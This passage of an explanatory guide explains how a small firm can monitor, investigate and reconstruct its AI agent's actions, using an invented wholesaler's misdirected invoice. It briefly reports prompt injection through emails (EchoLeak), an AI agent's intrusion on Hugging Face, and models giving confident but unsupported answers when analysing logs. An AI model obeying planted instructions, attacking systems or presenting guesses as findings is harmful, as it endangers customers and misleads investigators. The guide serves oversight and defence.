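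A monitor trained on past runs might do better than a general-purpose model. *PrefixGuard* is a small neural network that reads an agent's steps in order and estimates the risk that the run will fail. With a threshold intended to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. A large language model without this training was much worse at spotting runs at risk, and it needed a separate model call for every step. But at the wholesaler, a 10% false alarm rate would mean 20 false alarms and 100 minutes of checking a day. The monitor also has to learn from runs that someone has marked as successes or failures, and the wholesaler has almost no recorded failures.

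On this evidence, the wholesaler could let a model rank alerts or suggest extra ones within the budget, but should not let it close alerts from the fixed rules. Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that claims based on agent logs need reference criteria and validation. A buyer can therefore ask the vendor how many false alarms a day its product produced, on how many runs, and what share of those runs was harmful.

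### Reading a random sample

No alert rule will catch a fault that nobody has thought of. The wholesaler's agent might send a polite email promising free returns that the firm doesn't offer, which triggers no alert rule and causes no error. The only practical way to find such a fault is to read some of the runs that did not set off an alert.

The office manager should randomly choose which runs are read, for example with a spreadsheet's random number function, because choosing by eye would favour short or interesting ones. The firm must still record every run.

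A sample without faults also gives an upper limit on how common faults are. If the manager reads *n* random runs and finds no fault, the fault rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. This is because, if a fraction *p* of all runs has a fault, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is *(1 − p)^n*, which equals 5% when *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

Reading 60 runs a month at two minutes each would take the manager two hours. If none has a fault, the fault rate is probably below 5%, or 10 runs a day. After five months and 300 runs without a fault, that limit falls to 1%, but a change to the agent, such as a new model or new instructions, would restart the count. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 would take 6,000 fault-free runs, which means reading every run for six weeks. Sampling is therefore good at finding common faults but nearly useless for rare ones, which need rules and caps.

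The same arithmetic applies to a vendor's test results. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 50 false alerts in the balanced test, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 12 false alarms a day at the wholesaler.

The limit of 3 ÷ *n* assumes that the reader notices every fault. If the manager notices only half, the limit doubles to about 6 ÷ *n*. Because the testers' attention declined so quickly, reading three runs a day is likely to work better than reading 60 in an afternoon. The reader should know the returns policy and should check the agent's claims against the payment and shipping records as well as reading the email.

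When a sample reveals a fault, the office manager can search the log for other runs with the same features. If the fault has a clear sign, such as the words "free returns" in an outgoing email, the manager can add an alert rule for it. The manager would first test the rule on the stored runs to see how much of the daily 15 minutes its alerts would take.

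## Reconstructing what an agent did and rehearsing it

An alert or a complaint shows the office manager that something went wrong, but rarely why. Suppose a café complains on Friday afternoon that it received a bakery's invoice on Tuesday. By now the wholesaler's agent has its own account, its log entries carry a run identifier, and the tool that searches the customer database keeps its own log. The manager can probably explain the mistake from these records, as long as nobody destroys any of them in the first hour after the complaint.

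### Preserving the records before reading them

The manager should first pause the agent. Another run could repeat the mistake or overwrite evidence, because some agents update a memory file as they work. Switching off the trigger or disabling the agent's account is enough. Deleting or reinstalling the agent could remove its history. Staff will have to answer about 25 customer emails an hour during the pause, so the manager can restart the agent with attachments switched off once the records have been copied.

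Even a restart can destroy evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces that the open-source assistant OpenClaw leaves on a computer. The version they tested deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when the program starts or when someone changes its logging settings. If OpenClaw had been running since Tuesday, restarting it on Friday to try to fix a problem could delete Tuesday's log. Conversation transcripts are safer, since deleting a session only renames its file.

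Next, the owner suspends deletion in every system involved, and the manager exports the logs, starting with those that will expire soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears. The full text that the software assembled for the model is near the top of the list, because it usually disappears when the request ends unless something logged it. Logs, document stores and the agent's memory last longer, and the model and its training data last longest.

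They describe a firm like the wholesaler as having "grey-box" access, meaning that it can reach the logs, prompts and tool calls but not the model itself. They advise such a firm to copy the logs, the configuration and any documents the agent searches, and to record a hash and a time for each copy. They have not tested the procedure on a collection of real investigations, but this part takes little effort to follow.

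The wholesaler's manager copies the product log first because it lasts 30 days, while the mail server log lasts 90. The manager also copies the agent's instructions, tool list and memory, and notes who made each copy and when. These copies show the versions in place on Friday, so the manager needs the dated list of changes to learn what the agent's instructions were on Tuesday.

### Working back from the effect

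Before opening the logs, the manager should write down the question, for example "How did the bakery's invoice reach the café, and has the same fault affected anyone else?" The second part of the question determines how many weeks of records to search, and the answer may affect what the firm has to tell the regulator.

The manager starts with the effect, the email in the café's inbox. The café can forward it as an attachment, which normally preserves the message identifier, and the manager can use that identifier to find the matching entry in the mail server's log among the day's 200 or so replies. The agent did not write that entry, whereas starting with the agent's chat history would let its own version of events shape the rest of the investigation.

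An investigator can use the message identifier to find the tool call that sent the email, then use the run identifier on that call to find the rest of the run. Gruber and Hilgert also trace backwards, from each significant action to the user's message, stored memory or scheduled job that led to it. In OpenClaw, the transcript and the runtime log both contain an identifier for each tool call, so an investigator can join them.

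When log entries share no identifier, the manager can match them by time. Gruber and Hilgert did this for OpenClaw log entries that list the tools available to the model without naming the session, matching them to the run that had started just before. The manager first needs to convert every time to one zone. Sending a test email through the agent and comparing its times in the two logs will show how far their clocks differ.

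Sometimes an agent's log is not enough to find the cause of an error. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote one research report containing incorrect information while completing its other tasks correctly. Its log listed the research plan, the web pages it had opened and its requests to the model's provider. To find the cause, the analyst also had to trace values through the application's source code. A firm that buys its agent normally doesn't have the source code, so it would have to ask the vendor to do this.

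The manager should then list which records are missing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking records so that an auditor can tell exactly which ones are unavailable. The wholesaler can look for simpler signs, such as a gap in the entry numbers, a tool call without a result, or an email in the mail server's log that matches no tool call.

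### The invoice timeline

By Friday evening the manager has this timeline, with the mail server's times converted from UTC. The agent's platform numbers log entries as it creates them, and the log keeps the parameters of tool calls but not their results.

| Time on Tuesday | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:13:50 | Mail server | The café's email arrives, asking for its May invoice |
| 10:14:02 | Agent log, entry 1 | A run starts, triggered by that email |
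| 10:14:05 | Agent log, entry 2 | The agent reads the email and an older one from the same correspondence |
| 10:14:11 | Agent log, entry 3 | The agent searches the database for customer 4417, the café |
| Unknown | Agent log, entry 4 | Missing |
| 10:14:32 | Agent log, entry 5 | The agent sends a reply with invoice 20815, which belongs to the bakery |
| 10:14:33 | Mail server | The message leaves the agent's account for the café's address |

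Someone who overlooked the missing entry would see that the agent searched for the right customer and then sent the wrong invoice, and would conclude that the database had returned the wrong file. The firm would ask the database's vendor to look for misfiled invoices and would put the agent back to work unchanged.

That conclusion is unsafe because the missing entry means the agent did something between the search and the reply. On Monday, the outside IT company retrieves the database tool's own log, which has two searches with this run's identifier. The first, for customer 4417, found no invoice for May. Eight seconds later, the agent searched for customer 4471, the bakery, and the database correctly returned invoice 20815.

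The database had worked properly, and the agent had searched for the wrong customer. Without the tool's log, the manager could only have reported that the cause was probably either a database fault or a mistaken search by the agent.

The new explanation also changes the search for other victims. The manager compares the customer number in each recorded search with the customer linked to the recipient's address, and finds 12 mismatches from the past six months besides the café's. Eleven are replies to an accountant who handles invoices for several customers. The twelfth is another misdirected invoice, which nobody had reported.

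### Testing rival explanations

Investigators still need to explain why the agent used the bakery's number. The model may have swapped two digits, someone may have planted the number, or the agent may have found it in the older email. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the possibility that a working model caused harm without an attack, so that investigators do not assume every incident is hostile.

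The manager opens the older email and finds that a salesperson had mistyped the café's customer number as 4471. That makes the email a plausible cause, but the model could have swapped the digits even without it.

Replaying the café's request in a test copy of the system can help separate the two. Suppose the agent searches for the bakery in seven of ten runs with the older email and in none of ten runs without it. If the email made no difference, the chance that all seven errors would occur in the runs with the email is about 1 in 650. With only three runs of each kind and two errors, the chance that both would occur in the runs with the email is 1 in 5, so a few replays would provide little evidence.

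The replay shows that the email can cause the mistake, but not that it did so on Tuesday. The provider may also have updated the model since then, so the manager should compare the model version in the two sets of records. Gruber and Hilgert caution that even a complete copy of an agent's inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation, because the same inputs can lead the model to act differently.

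The manager can now grade each finding as supported, inferred or undetermined. A finding is supported if it is shown directly by a record that another person could open and check. It is inferred if no record shows it directly but it fits the records better than the alternatives do. It is undetermined if the records that would decide it are missing or contradict each other.

| Finding | Grade | Basis |
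|---|---|---|
| The agent's account sent the bakery's invoice to the café | Supported | Mail server's log and the café's copy |
| The agent searched for the bakery after finding no May invoice for the café | Supported | Database tool's log |
| The wrong number came from the salesperson's email | Inferred | The text of the email and the replays |
| The reason entry 4 is missing | Undetermined | No record of the exporter's work at that time |

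A broken exporter is the most likely reason for the missing entry, but Gruber and Hilgert treat a similar mismatch in OpenClaw as a possible sign of tampering. If a tool call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. The manager should therefore not settle on a reason until the IT company has checked the exporter.

An investigation may also have to establish how far the agent acted on its own initiative. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent derived from an unclear instruction, those it started by itself, and those that are indeterminate. The café asked for an invoice but never asked the agent to try another customer number, so the agent probably derived the second search from an unclear instruction.

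### What investigators need from the supplier

The café's case was easy because the fault lay in records the wholesaler could obtain. Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need for a wider range of incidents and link each item to the causes it could reveal. For instance, a tool's error messages help identify a problem in the agent's surroundings, while a change log helps identify a fault in the system's design. For the wholesaler, the list divides roughly as follows.

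| Information | What the wholesaler can supply | What only the supplier is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Customers' emails, its own instructions to the agent, exported tool calls | The supplier's hidden instructions, the complete input to the model, records from internal filters, any fuller reasoning text |
| System documentation and access | Published documents and the model name in its logs | Internal change logs, training methods and data, and the means to rerun the exact version |
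| Tool information | Permissions, account settings, and errors and data in its own applications | The inner workings and error records of tools that the supplier runs |

An organisation that runs an agent on its own computer can still see less of the model's reasoning than the model's provider can. Gruber and Hilgert had every file of an OpenClaw installation, but the files contained only the reasoning that the provider had chosen to return. For leading models such as Claude and Gemini, that meant summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text.

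Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with an invented financial firm whose agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its own store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but only the model's provider can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. They add that there is no standard process for obtaining this evidence, so the firm depends on the provider's cooperation.

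EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, was similar. A malicious email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest that weak software filters, the content of the email and the model's handling of instructions all contributed. To establish how much each contributed, they would have needed the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and the documentation and change logs for Microsoft's defences.

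Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports name the exact model and version, describe the tools and include redacted logs. They suggest that in serious cases investigators might get secure access to the same version of the model. These are only recommendations, so a supplier may refuse to follow them for a customer with 30 employees.

A precise request is more likely to get an answer than a general complaint. The manager should give the run or conversation identifier, the time and one or two narrow questions, such as "Did the model or your instructions to it change between Monday and Tuesday?" Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can find the relevant logs if a user's report includes a conversation identifier.

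The firm should send the request on the day of the complaint. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with approved customers to keep nothing, in which case the supplier may have no text to provide. If the supplier refuses or has nothing, the affected finding remains undetermined, and the manager's report should record what the firm asked for and when.

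### Asking a chatbot to read the logs

The manager can read the eight tool calls of one run without help. Six months of runs are much harder to read, and the manager may be tempted to upload the whole export to a chatbot.

Models can review more records than people can. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that models analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The company's later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

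The wholesaler's agent would need 11 working days to make that many tool calls. OpenAI's own investigation was far larger, with more than seven billion logs, according to Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*. Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, which it matched with records from its own platform, so the true total may be higher than the 17,600 actions it recovered. Hugging Face also had security staff and outside specialists. Its disclosure gives no error rate for the models' work.

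*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that measured a kind of error that is easy to miss. The experiment used 64 cases from simulated banking tasks. In each, an agent had made a tool call containing some value, such as the account number for a transfer, and had been told to cite the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3".

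GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find from the logs which earlier records contained the value and which of those the agent had cited. The label "in-3" identifies the cited record only if a table shows which record it refers to. Yun and colleagues gave the models the logs with and without that table.

In 28 of the 64 cases, the question could not be answered without the table, so the right response was to say so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did that in two cases and in the other 26 named a source that the evidence did not support. Of those 26 answers, 22 matched the correct answer in the complete records.

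| Model | Table supplied | Correctly declined to answer | Answer supported by the evidence | Unsupported answer | Unsupported answers that happened to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

A few answers fit none of the categories in the table, for instance because the model declined to answer when it had enough evidence.

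The 22 lucky answers are worrying because a manager who checked a handful of such answers would find most of them right and might stop checking. All 26 answers were definite, and nothing in their form distinguished the 22 correct ones from the other four. The model had found every record containing the values in all 64 cases, so its search was not at fault.

Asking a second chatbot would not have solved the problem, because without the table the two models gave the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 cases. Adding the agent's own explanation of its actions did not help the models find the values. When Yun and colleagues added the explanation in a separate test, Luna's correct answers fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, although differences this small may be due to chance.

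Supplying the table helped a great deal, but 15 of each model's answers in the 64 cases still did not match what the evidence justified. An ordinary script that compared text and looked up labels made no errors, with or without the table. When the table was missing, the script reported that the answer could not be determined.

The experiment covered 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with one answer per model in each condition. Yun and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a newer model that reasons before it answers might guess less often. No human investigators took part for comparison. Even if the error rates change, the practical lesson holds because a guess is still not evidence.

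The wholesaler could easily create the same problem. Suppose the agent log shows that a reply included "file-2", and a separate table links "file-2" to invoice 20815. If the manager exports the log without the table, a chatbot may pick the most likely invoice and present it as fact. The export should therefore include the table, the tool calls in order, their results and the original customer request.

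A spreadsheet lookup should do the matching, because it either finds an identifier or returns an error. The chatbot is better suited to suggesting where to look and which explanations to test. The manager should ask it to cite a record identifier for each statement, or write "undetermined" if there is none. The manager should then open every record that a finding depends on.

A log can also contain instructions that an outsider planted in an email, and a chatbot given the log may follow them just as the agent did. Customers' data should go only to a service whose contract covers it. The hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused to process the attack material, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. Invoices are unlikely to cause a refusal, but a log containing malicious instructions might.

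### When the logs are missing

If the agent's log is gone, other records may still show what happened, even if they cannot show why. The café still has its email, the payment service has a record of the refunds, and the IT company may have a backup of the mailbox. Gruber and Hilgert could recover earlier versions of some files from OpenClaw transcripts, because a transcript includes the text that the agent read or wrote. The transcripts did not show changes that a person made outside the agent.

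Researchers are also trying to recover information from the agent's output alone. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text as a model generates it. Someone with the key can later use the signal to estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed 82% to 87% of passages correctly.

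With every label that identified an agent removed, agent-level attribution was correct only 21.51% to 24.45% of the time, while the comparison methods reached at most 4.17%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result looks close to guesswork, but the other methods' low scores suggest that the measure was stricter than a simple choice between agents. Either way, the attribution is too inaccurate to assign blame.

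Whoever runs the model also has to install the method before the incident. It identifies the author of a text, so it cannot show which invoice an agent opened or whether anyone approved a refund. With only one agent, the wholesaler would gain nothing from it. Nian and colleagues tested their own tool and do not present it as a substitute for logging.

### Rehearsing with 40 known actions

A firm can check whether its records are good enough before a complaint arrives. Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw by carrying out known actions, copying the disk after each one and comparing the copies to see what had changed. They then checked the recovered traces against what they had put in. The wholesaler can use the same idea without copying disks.

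The owner or the IT company prepares the rehearsal without involving the person who would investigate a real incident. Over two ordinary days, the preparer sends requests from two made-up customers until the agent has carried out 40 actions. Refunds go to the firm's own card, and the preparer cancels the shipments before they leave the warehouse.

The preparer has to write down what the agent did, not what the request was meant to make it do. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent has read a record, so the preparer can put a code word in the test customer's record and nowhere else, then ask the agent for it. A correct reply shows that the agent opened the record.

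The investigator receives only the customers' names and the dates, and lists everything the agent did for them. Suppose the result looks like this:

| Type of action | Carried out | Found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Refunds | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Customer records changed | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Shipments started | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Customer records read | 10 | 5 | 50% |
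| Total | 40 | 34 | 85% |

Action coverage is the share of actions that the investigator found, which here is 34 of 40, or 85%. Five of the six missed actions were reads, so an investigator with these records could explain almost any wrong refund but would often be unable to tell which customers' details the agent had seen.

If each action needs six fields, the 34 actions need 204 fields. The investigator recovered 153 of them correctly, which gives a record fidelity of 75%. All 40 actions need 240 fields, so the investigator correctly recovered 64% of the full record.

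The time taken also matters. If the work took five hours, the manager spent about nine minutes on each action found. Waiting another two days for the IT company to send a log would be more serious, because it could delay a breach notice. A read-only login, rather than better logging, might fix that delay.

The preparer should also send a few emails by hand from the shared mailbox. If the investigator lists 36 actions and two of them were the preparer's, coverage is still 85%, but the investigator has relied on the records and attributed a person's work to the agent. The preparer can also check the grades. A wrong finding marked "undetermined" does little harm, while a wrong one marked "supported" means the investigator accepted weak evidence. A chatbot can take the same test with the same export.

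Forty actions give only a rough measurement. If they were a random sample of the agent's work, a result of 34 would be consistent with a true coverage of about 71% to 93%, so an increase to 37 at the next rehearsal could be luck. But if the cause of missing half the reads is visible, such as a database setting that nobody switched on, the firm can fix it without waiting for more data.

A rehearsal the next day tests the records when they are most complete, but complaints can arrive months later. The firm could have another person investigate the same 40 actions after 35 days, when the full text has expired under its 30-day limit. Coverage should stay the same, and any fall in fidelity would show which details the firm could no longer recover if a complaint came late. Rehearsing twice a year is probably enough, with an extra rehearsal after a change of agent product, subscription plan or exporter.

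### Comparing the two logs every month

Between rehearsals, the manager can compare the agent log with the application logs once a month. It is better to match individual records by an identifier that appears in both than to compare only totals, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

At about ten refunds a day, a month might bring 208 refunds in the payment service and 205 in the agent log. The totals differ by only three, but matching the refund references shows seven discrepancies. Five refunds are only in the payment service, two are only in the agent log, and the other 203 are in both.

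The five refunds missing from the agent log deserve attention first, because money left the firm without a record of why. The exporter may have failed, the tool may have repeated a refund after an error, or someone else may have used the agent's payment key. The two that appear only in the agent log may be requests the payment service later rejected, or refunds from the last night of the month, which fall in different months if one log uses UTC and the other local time.

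This comparison also measures the agent log's coverage of real refunds. The log contains 203 of the 208, or 97.6%. The manager can measure coverage of emails the same way, by comparing message identifiers for messages from the agent's account, but still needs the rehearsal to measure coverage of any reads that the database does not log.

A spreadsheet can match the references in a few minutes, and checking seven discrepancies at five minutes each would take another 35 minutes. Unexplained discrepancies should stay on the list with their dates, since several on the same day may point to an outage. The outside accountant already checks refunds every quarter and could repeat the comparison for one of the three months, so that someone other than the office manager, who set up the agent, also checks it.

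## Why many small organisations cannot reconstruct what an agent did

After much work on its accounts, logs and storage, the wholesaler can now explain most of what its agent does. Few firms of 30 people are likely to have done as much. Security companies often claim that most organisations cannot tell what their agents did, which is plausible for small firms, but the published surveys do not test it. The official surveys cover ordinary computer logs, and many commercial ones measure how confident respondents are.

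### Official figures on logging

The best British evidence comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The survey counted a business as logging and monitoring if the business used tools designed for security monitoring or monitored its users' activity in any way. 48% of all businesses met this definition, as did 80% of those with 50 to 249 employees and 91% of larger ones. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so the 48% mainly describes them. The figure for businesses of the wholesaler's size is probably between 48% and 80%.

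A firm could pass this test by having a tool for detecting intruders, even if its customer database kept no record of who opened what. Spain's national statistics office, INE, asks the more relevant question of whether firms keep log files they can analyse after a security incident. The Spanish figures in this table cover only firms that apply at least one security measure.

| Employees | Spain: keep logs to analyse after an incident | Spain: have a system to detect suspicious activity | UK: use an outside security provider | UK: have reviewed the risks from direct suppliers |
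|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 31% | 34% | 64% | 22% |
| 50 to 249 | 58% | 57% | 70% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 84% | 82% | 42% | 48% |

Only about 28% of Spanish firms with 10 to 49 employees keep such logs, and about one in ten applies no security measure at all. Across the EU, 45% of enterprises with ten or more employees kept such logs in 2019, according to the European Commission.

Most small Spanish firms do not report keeping logs for later analysis, but this does not show that most small firms with an agent could not trace its actions. Many online products keep some logs by default, and a respondent who has never needed them may not know they exist. In DSIT's survey, the person most responsible for security answered the questions, and 22% of businesses still did not know whether they had cyber insurance. Firms that use agents may also be better equipped than other small firms. However,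 a firm can keep excellent server logs that contain nothing about an agent running on a vendor's computers.

The phrase "most small businesses" is also a problem, because most small businesses have no agent to trace. In DSIT's survey, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, and the government's separate AI research found agents in only about one business in a hundred. The useful figure would be the share of small firms using agents that can reconstruct what their agents did, but neither DSIT's logging measure nor INE's question provides it.

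### What the commercial surveys asked

Commercial surveys deal with AI more directly but call for more caution. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* lists common weaknesses in other surveys, including leaving out very small firms and collecting answers only online. Many sponsors of commercial surveys also sell a remedy for the problem they measure.

Even estimates of AI use differ widely. KESQ's *3/4 of small businesses don't trust AI for basic tasks* (2026) reports a survey by Bluevine, a financial company for small businesses, in which 74% of American respondents were using or testing AI. Some of the gap between that and DSIT's 21% comes from the different country, the later date and the inclusion of firms that were only testing AI. But Bluevine also found that only one in ten of its own active customers used an AI tool. That count misses free tools if it relies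 on payments, but the sevenfold difference between Bluevine's two figures suggests that estimates depend heavily on the method used.

Two surveys of smaller firms asked about unapproved AI tools, and both produced a figure of 35%. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Pax8, a marketplace for AI and cloud software, in which 35% of firms had discovered such tools. *Small Business Cybersecurity Lags Your Team's AI Habit* (Under30CEO) describes one by the insurer Nationwide, in which 35% of owners believed their staff used them. The Pax8 figure would exclude firms that had unapproved tools but never looked for them.

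TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?* reports a third survey, by the website Startups.co.uk, which asked leaders how easily they could explain AI outputs to other people. Explaining an output is a different skill from tracing an action. An owner might be unable to explain how a model reached a sales forecast yet easily find out who received it.

The most alarming figures come mainly from larger organisations. Redelinghuys, a manager at the security company TrendAI, cites a report on how much of their agents' work security leaders can see in *Can you prove what your AI agent did?*, and admits that TrendAI has not solved the problem either. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) gives figures on stopping agents, and Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) covers a survey by the data protection company Veeam. Under30CEO's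 *AI Agent Monitoring Gap* reports a survey on monitoring by New Relic, which sells monitoring products. Wang and colleagues cite the consultancy Deloitte on how organisations govern agents.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result | Sponsor's or author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax8, in Mousicos | Small and mid-sized firms already engaged with AI | Discovery of unapproved AI in the past six months | 35% | Sells AI and cloud software |
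| Nationwide, in Under30CEO | Owners of small and mid-market firms, online, July 2026 | Belief that staff use unauthorised AI | 35% | Sells insurance |
| Bluevine, in KESQ | 942 US small-business owners and financial decision-makers, April 2026 | Using or testing AI | 74% | Sells financial services to small firms |
| Startups.co.uk, in TechRadar | Business leaders | Difficulty explaining AI outputs | 25% | Publishes for new businesses |
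| Veeam, in Help Net Security | Organisations, including chief executives and security chiefs | Running or piloting agents | 88% | Sells data protection |
| New Relic, in Under30CEO | 2,575 people worldwide | Monitoring of agents | 44% | Sells monitoring |
| CISO AI Risk Report, in Redelinghuys | Security leaders | Lack of "real visibility" into agents | 92% | Quoted by a security company's manager |
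| IDC | Security leaders | Inability to shut down a rogue agent | 35% | Sells research on governing agents |
| Deloitte, in Wang and colleagues | Companies | A mature model for governing agents | 21% | Sells consultancy |

None of these questions measures whether a firm can reconstruct what an agent did. To measure that, a researcher would have to take a known set of agent actions and count how many each firm could find, as in the wholesaler's rehearsal. Asking people how much they think they can see is a poor substitute because the answer depends on who responds. In the Veeam survey, chief executives were far more confident than their security and technology chiefs that the company had a complete picture of its AI systems.

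Many of the 56% outside the New Relic survey's 44% may have no agents, so we cannot assume they run agents unmonitored. Among the financial firms in the survey, 38% monitored agents and 22% ran them with no monitoring. If those groups do not overlap, about 37% of the firms with agents (22 ÷ 60) left them unmonitored, and the remaining 40% of firms gave neither answer. Respondents put the average cost of an outage at $1.85 million an hour, so their answers are a poor guide to a wholesaler with 30 staff.

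### Seven links that all have to hold

An agent's action is hard to trace because several conditions must all hold, and missing just one can make tracing impossible. The firm has to know that the agent exists and be able to tell its actions from a person's. Someone must have switched on logging, and the log must have captured enough content. The record must still exist and share enough information with records from other systems to be linked to them, and someone must have the time and skill to link them.

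A firm can have most of these links in place and still be unable to explain an incident, because it needs all of them. If there were only five links, and each held independently in 80% of firms, all five would hold in about 33% of firms (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With all seven links, the share would fall to 21%. For 80% of firms to have all seven, each link would have to hold in about 97% of firms.

In practice, the links are correlated. A careful office manager who lists the firm's agents will probably also check the log settings, so several links tend to hold in the same firms. Suppose each link holds in 95% of the better-organised half of firms and 65% of the other half. The average for each link is still 80%, but all five now hold in about 44% of firms.

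Strengthening one link can weaken another. A firm that captures the full text of every email has a stronger content link, but it may delete that text sooner to protect customers' privacy, which weakens its retention link. Without knowing how often the links occur together, the share of firms with all five could be anywhere from 0%, if every firm lacks at least one, to 80%, if the same firms have them all.

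The published percentages are unsuitable for the calculation because they come from surveys that covered different countries and firms and asked different questions. The surveys also provide little or no data on three of the seven links.

| Link | Closest survey figure | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is known | 35% of AI-engaged firms found unapproved AI, in Mousicos | The figure includes AI that is not an agent, and misses firms that did not look |
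| Its actions are distinguishable | 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents from people, in the Cloud Security Alliance survey | A seller of access controls commissioned it, and the published figure has no breakdown by size |
| The log was on | 48% of UK businesses log or monitor something, according to DSIT | The log may cover a different system |
| Content was captured | None | A firm may have the log but not the customer number |
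| The record still exists | 31% of Spanish firms with 10 to 49 staff and some security measure keep logs, according to INE | The question does not cover how long they keep them |
| The sources can be joined | None | Each product may use its own identifiers |
| Someone has time and skill | 21% of UK businesses with fewer than ten staff have a formal incident plan, according to DSIT | A plan does not show that anyone can read a log |

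How much of the chain is needed also depends on the question. The wholesaler can find out how much the agent refunded from the payment service's record alone, but it may need all seven links to find out why.

### Plan prices and minimum seats

Small firms often lack detailed logs because vendors reserve the fullest records for their larger plans, as with ChatGPT and Claude. A firm with one agent may have to upgrade every employee's account to get records for that agent. If the plan has a minimum number of seats, the smallest firms may also have to pay for seats they don't use.

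The prices in this example are invented. Suppose the small-team plan costs $25 a person each month, and the plan with full logs costs $60 a person, with a minimum of 20 seats.

| Employees | Small-team plan, per month | Plan with logs, per month | Extra cost per year | Extra cost per employee per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $125 | $1,200 | $12,900 | $2,580 |
| 30 | $750 | $1,800 | $12,600 | $420 |
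| 200 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $84,000 | $420 |

The firm of five would pay slightly more in total than the firm of 30. Before rejecting such a plan, a buyer should ask whether it can upgrade only the people who run agents. If the wholesaler could buy just the minimum 20 seats and leave the other ten employees on the old plan, the extra cost would fall to $8,400 a year.

In DSIT's survey, 38% of businesses said that security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Only 22% considered security to a large extent. But a well-known vendor may protect its own servers well and still sell a plan with no usable log.

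Even a buyer who notices a gap may accept it. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT that the firm had recently adopted a new customer database without multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in, even though the interviewee had pointed out the gap during setup. A missing log is even easier to accept, because it causes no inconvenience until someone needs it. Money also plays a part. An interviewee at a small health and social care firm said the economy had strained its finances and it could not simply spend £18,000 on new computers.

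### IT contracts that leave out the agent

Small and medium-sized firms are the most likely to rely on an outside security provider. Large firms tend to have their own specialists, and very small ones may be unable to afford help.

An IT support contract typically covers a list of computers, user accounts and servers, which doesn't include an agent that the office manager bought online. The IT company may assume that the agent's vendor keeps the records, and the office manager may assume that the IT company does. The vendor and the IT company can both meet their contracts without anyone exporting the log.

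Relying on an outside IT provider can also discourage questions. The head of one small business told DSIT's interviewers that the IT provider had the final say, so the firm turned to it for help. That is reasonable for most matters, but a provider cannot protect records from an agent it does not know about. Only 22% of firms with 10 to 49 employees had formally reviewed the security risks from their direct suppliers, and the IT provider is often the supplier with the most access.

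The wholesaler could fix this with a one-page addition to its contract that lists the agents by name and states who switches on each application's log, who exports it and how long to keep the copies. The addition would also set an hourly rate for retrieving logs and a deadline for delivering them after an incident, perhaps one working day. At an assumed $120 an hour, three hours of retrieval would cost $360. The office manager should agree the rate beforehand, since an argument about the bill could use up much of the 72 hours allowed for reporting a data breach.

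The contract should cover the IT company's own agents too. If the IT company uses one to reset passwords or install software, that agent may have administrator access to all of the wholesaler's systems, including the logs. The wholesaler needs to know which account the agent uses and where its records are stored.

Outsourcing also has advantages. Some firms told DSIT that their provider could watch their systems outside office hours, which a small team cannot do. A provider that builds a log collector for one customer can also reuse most of the work for the next. If ten customers shared 40 hours of development, each would pay for four hours.

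### Personal accounts and desktop agents

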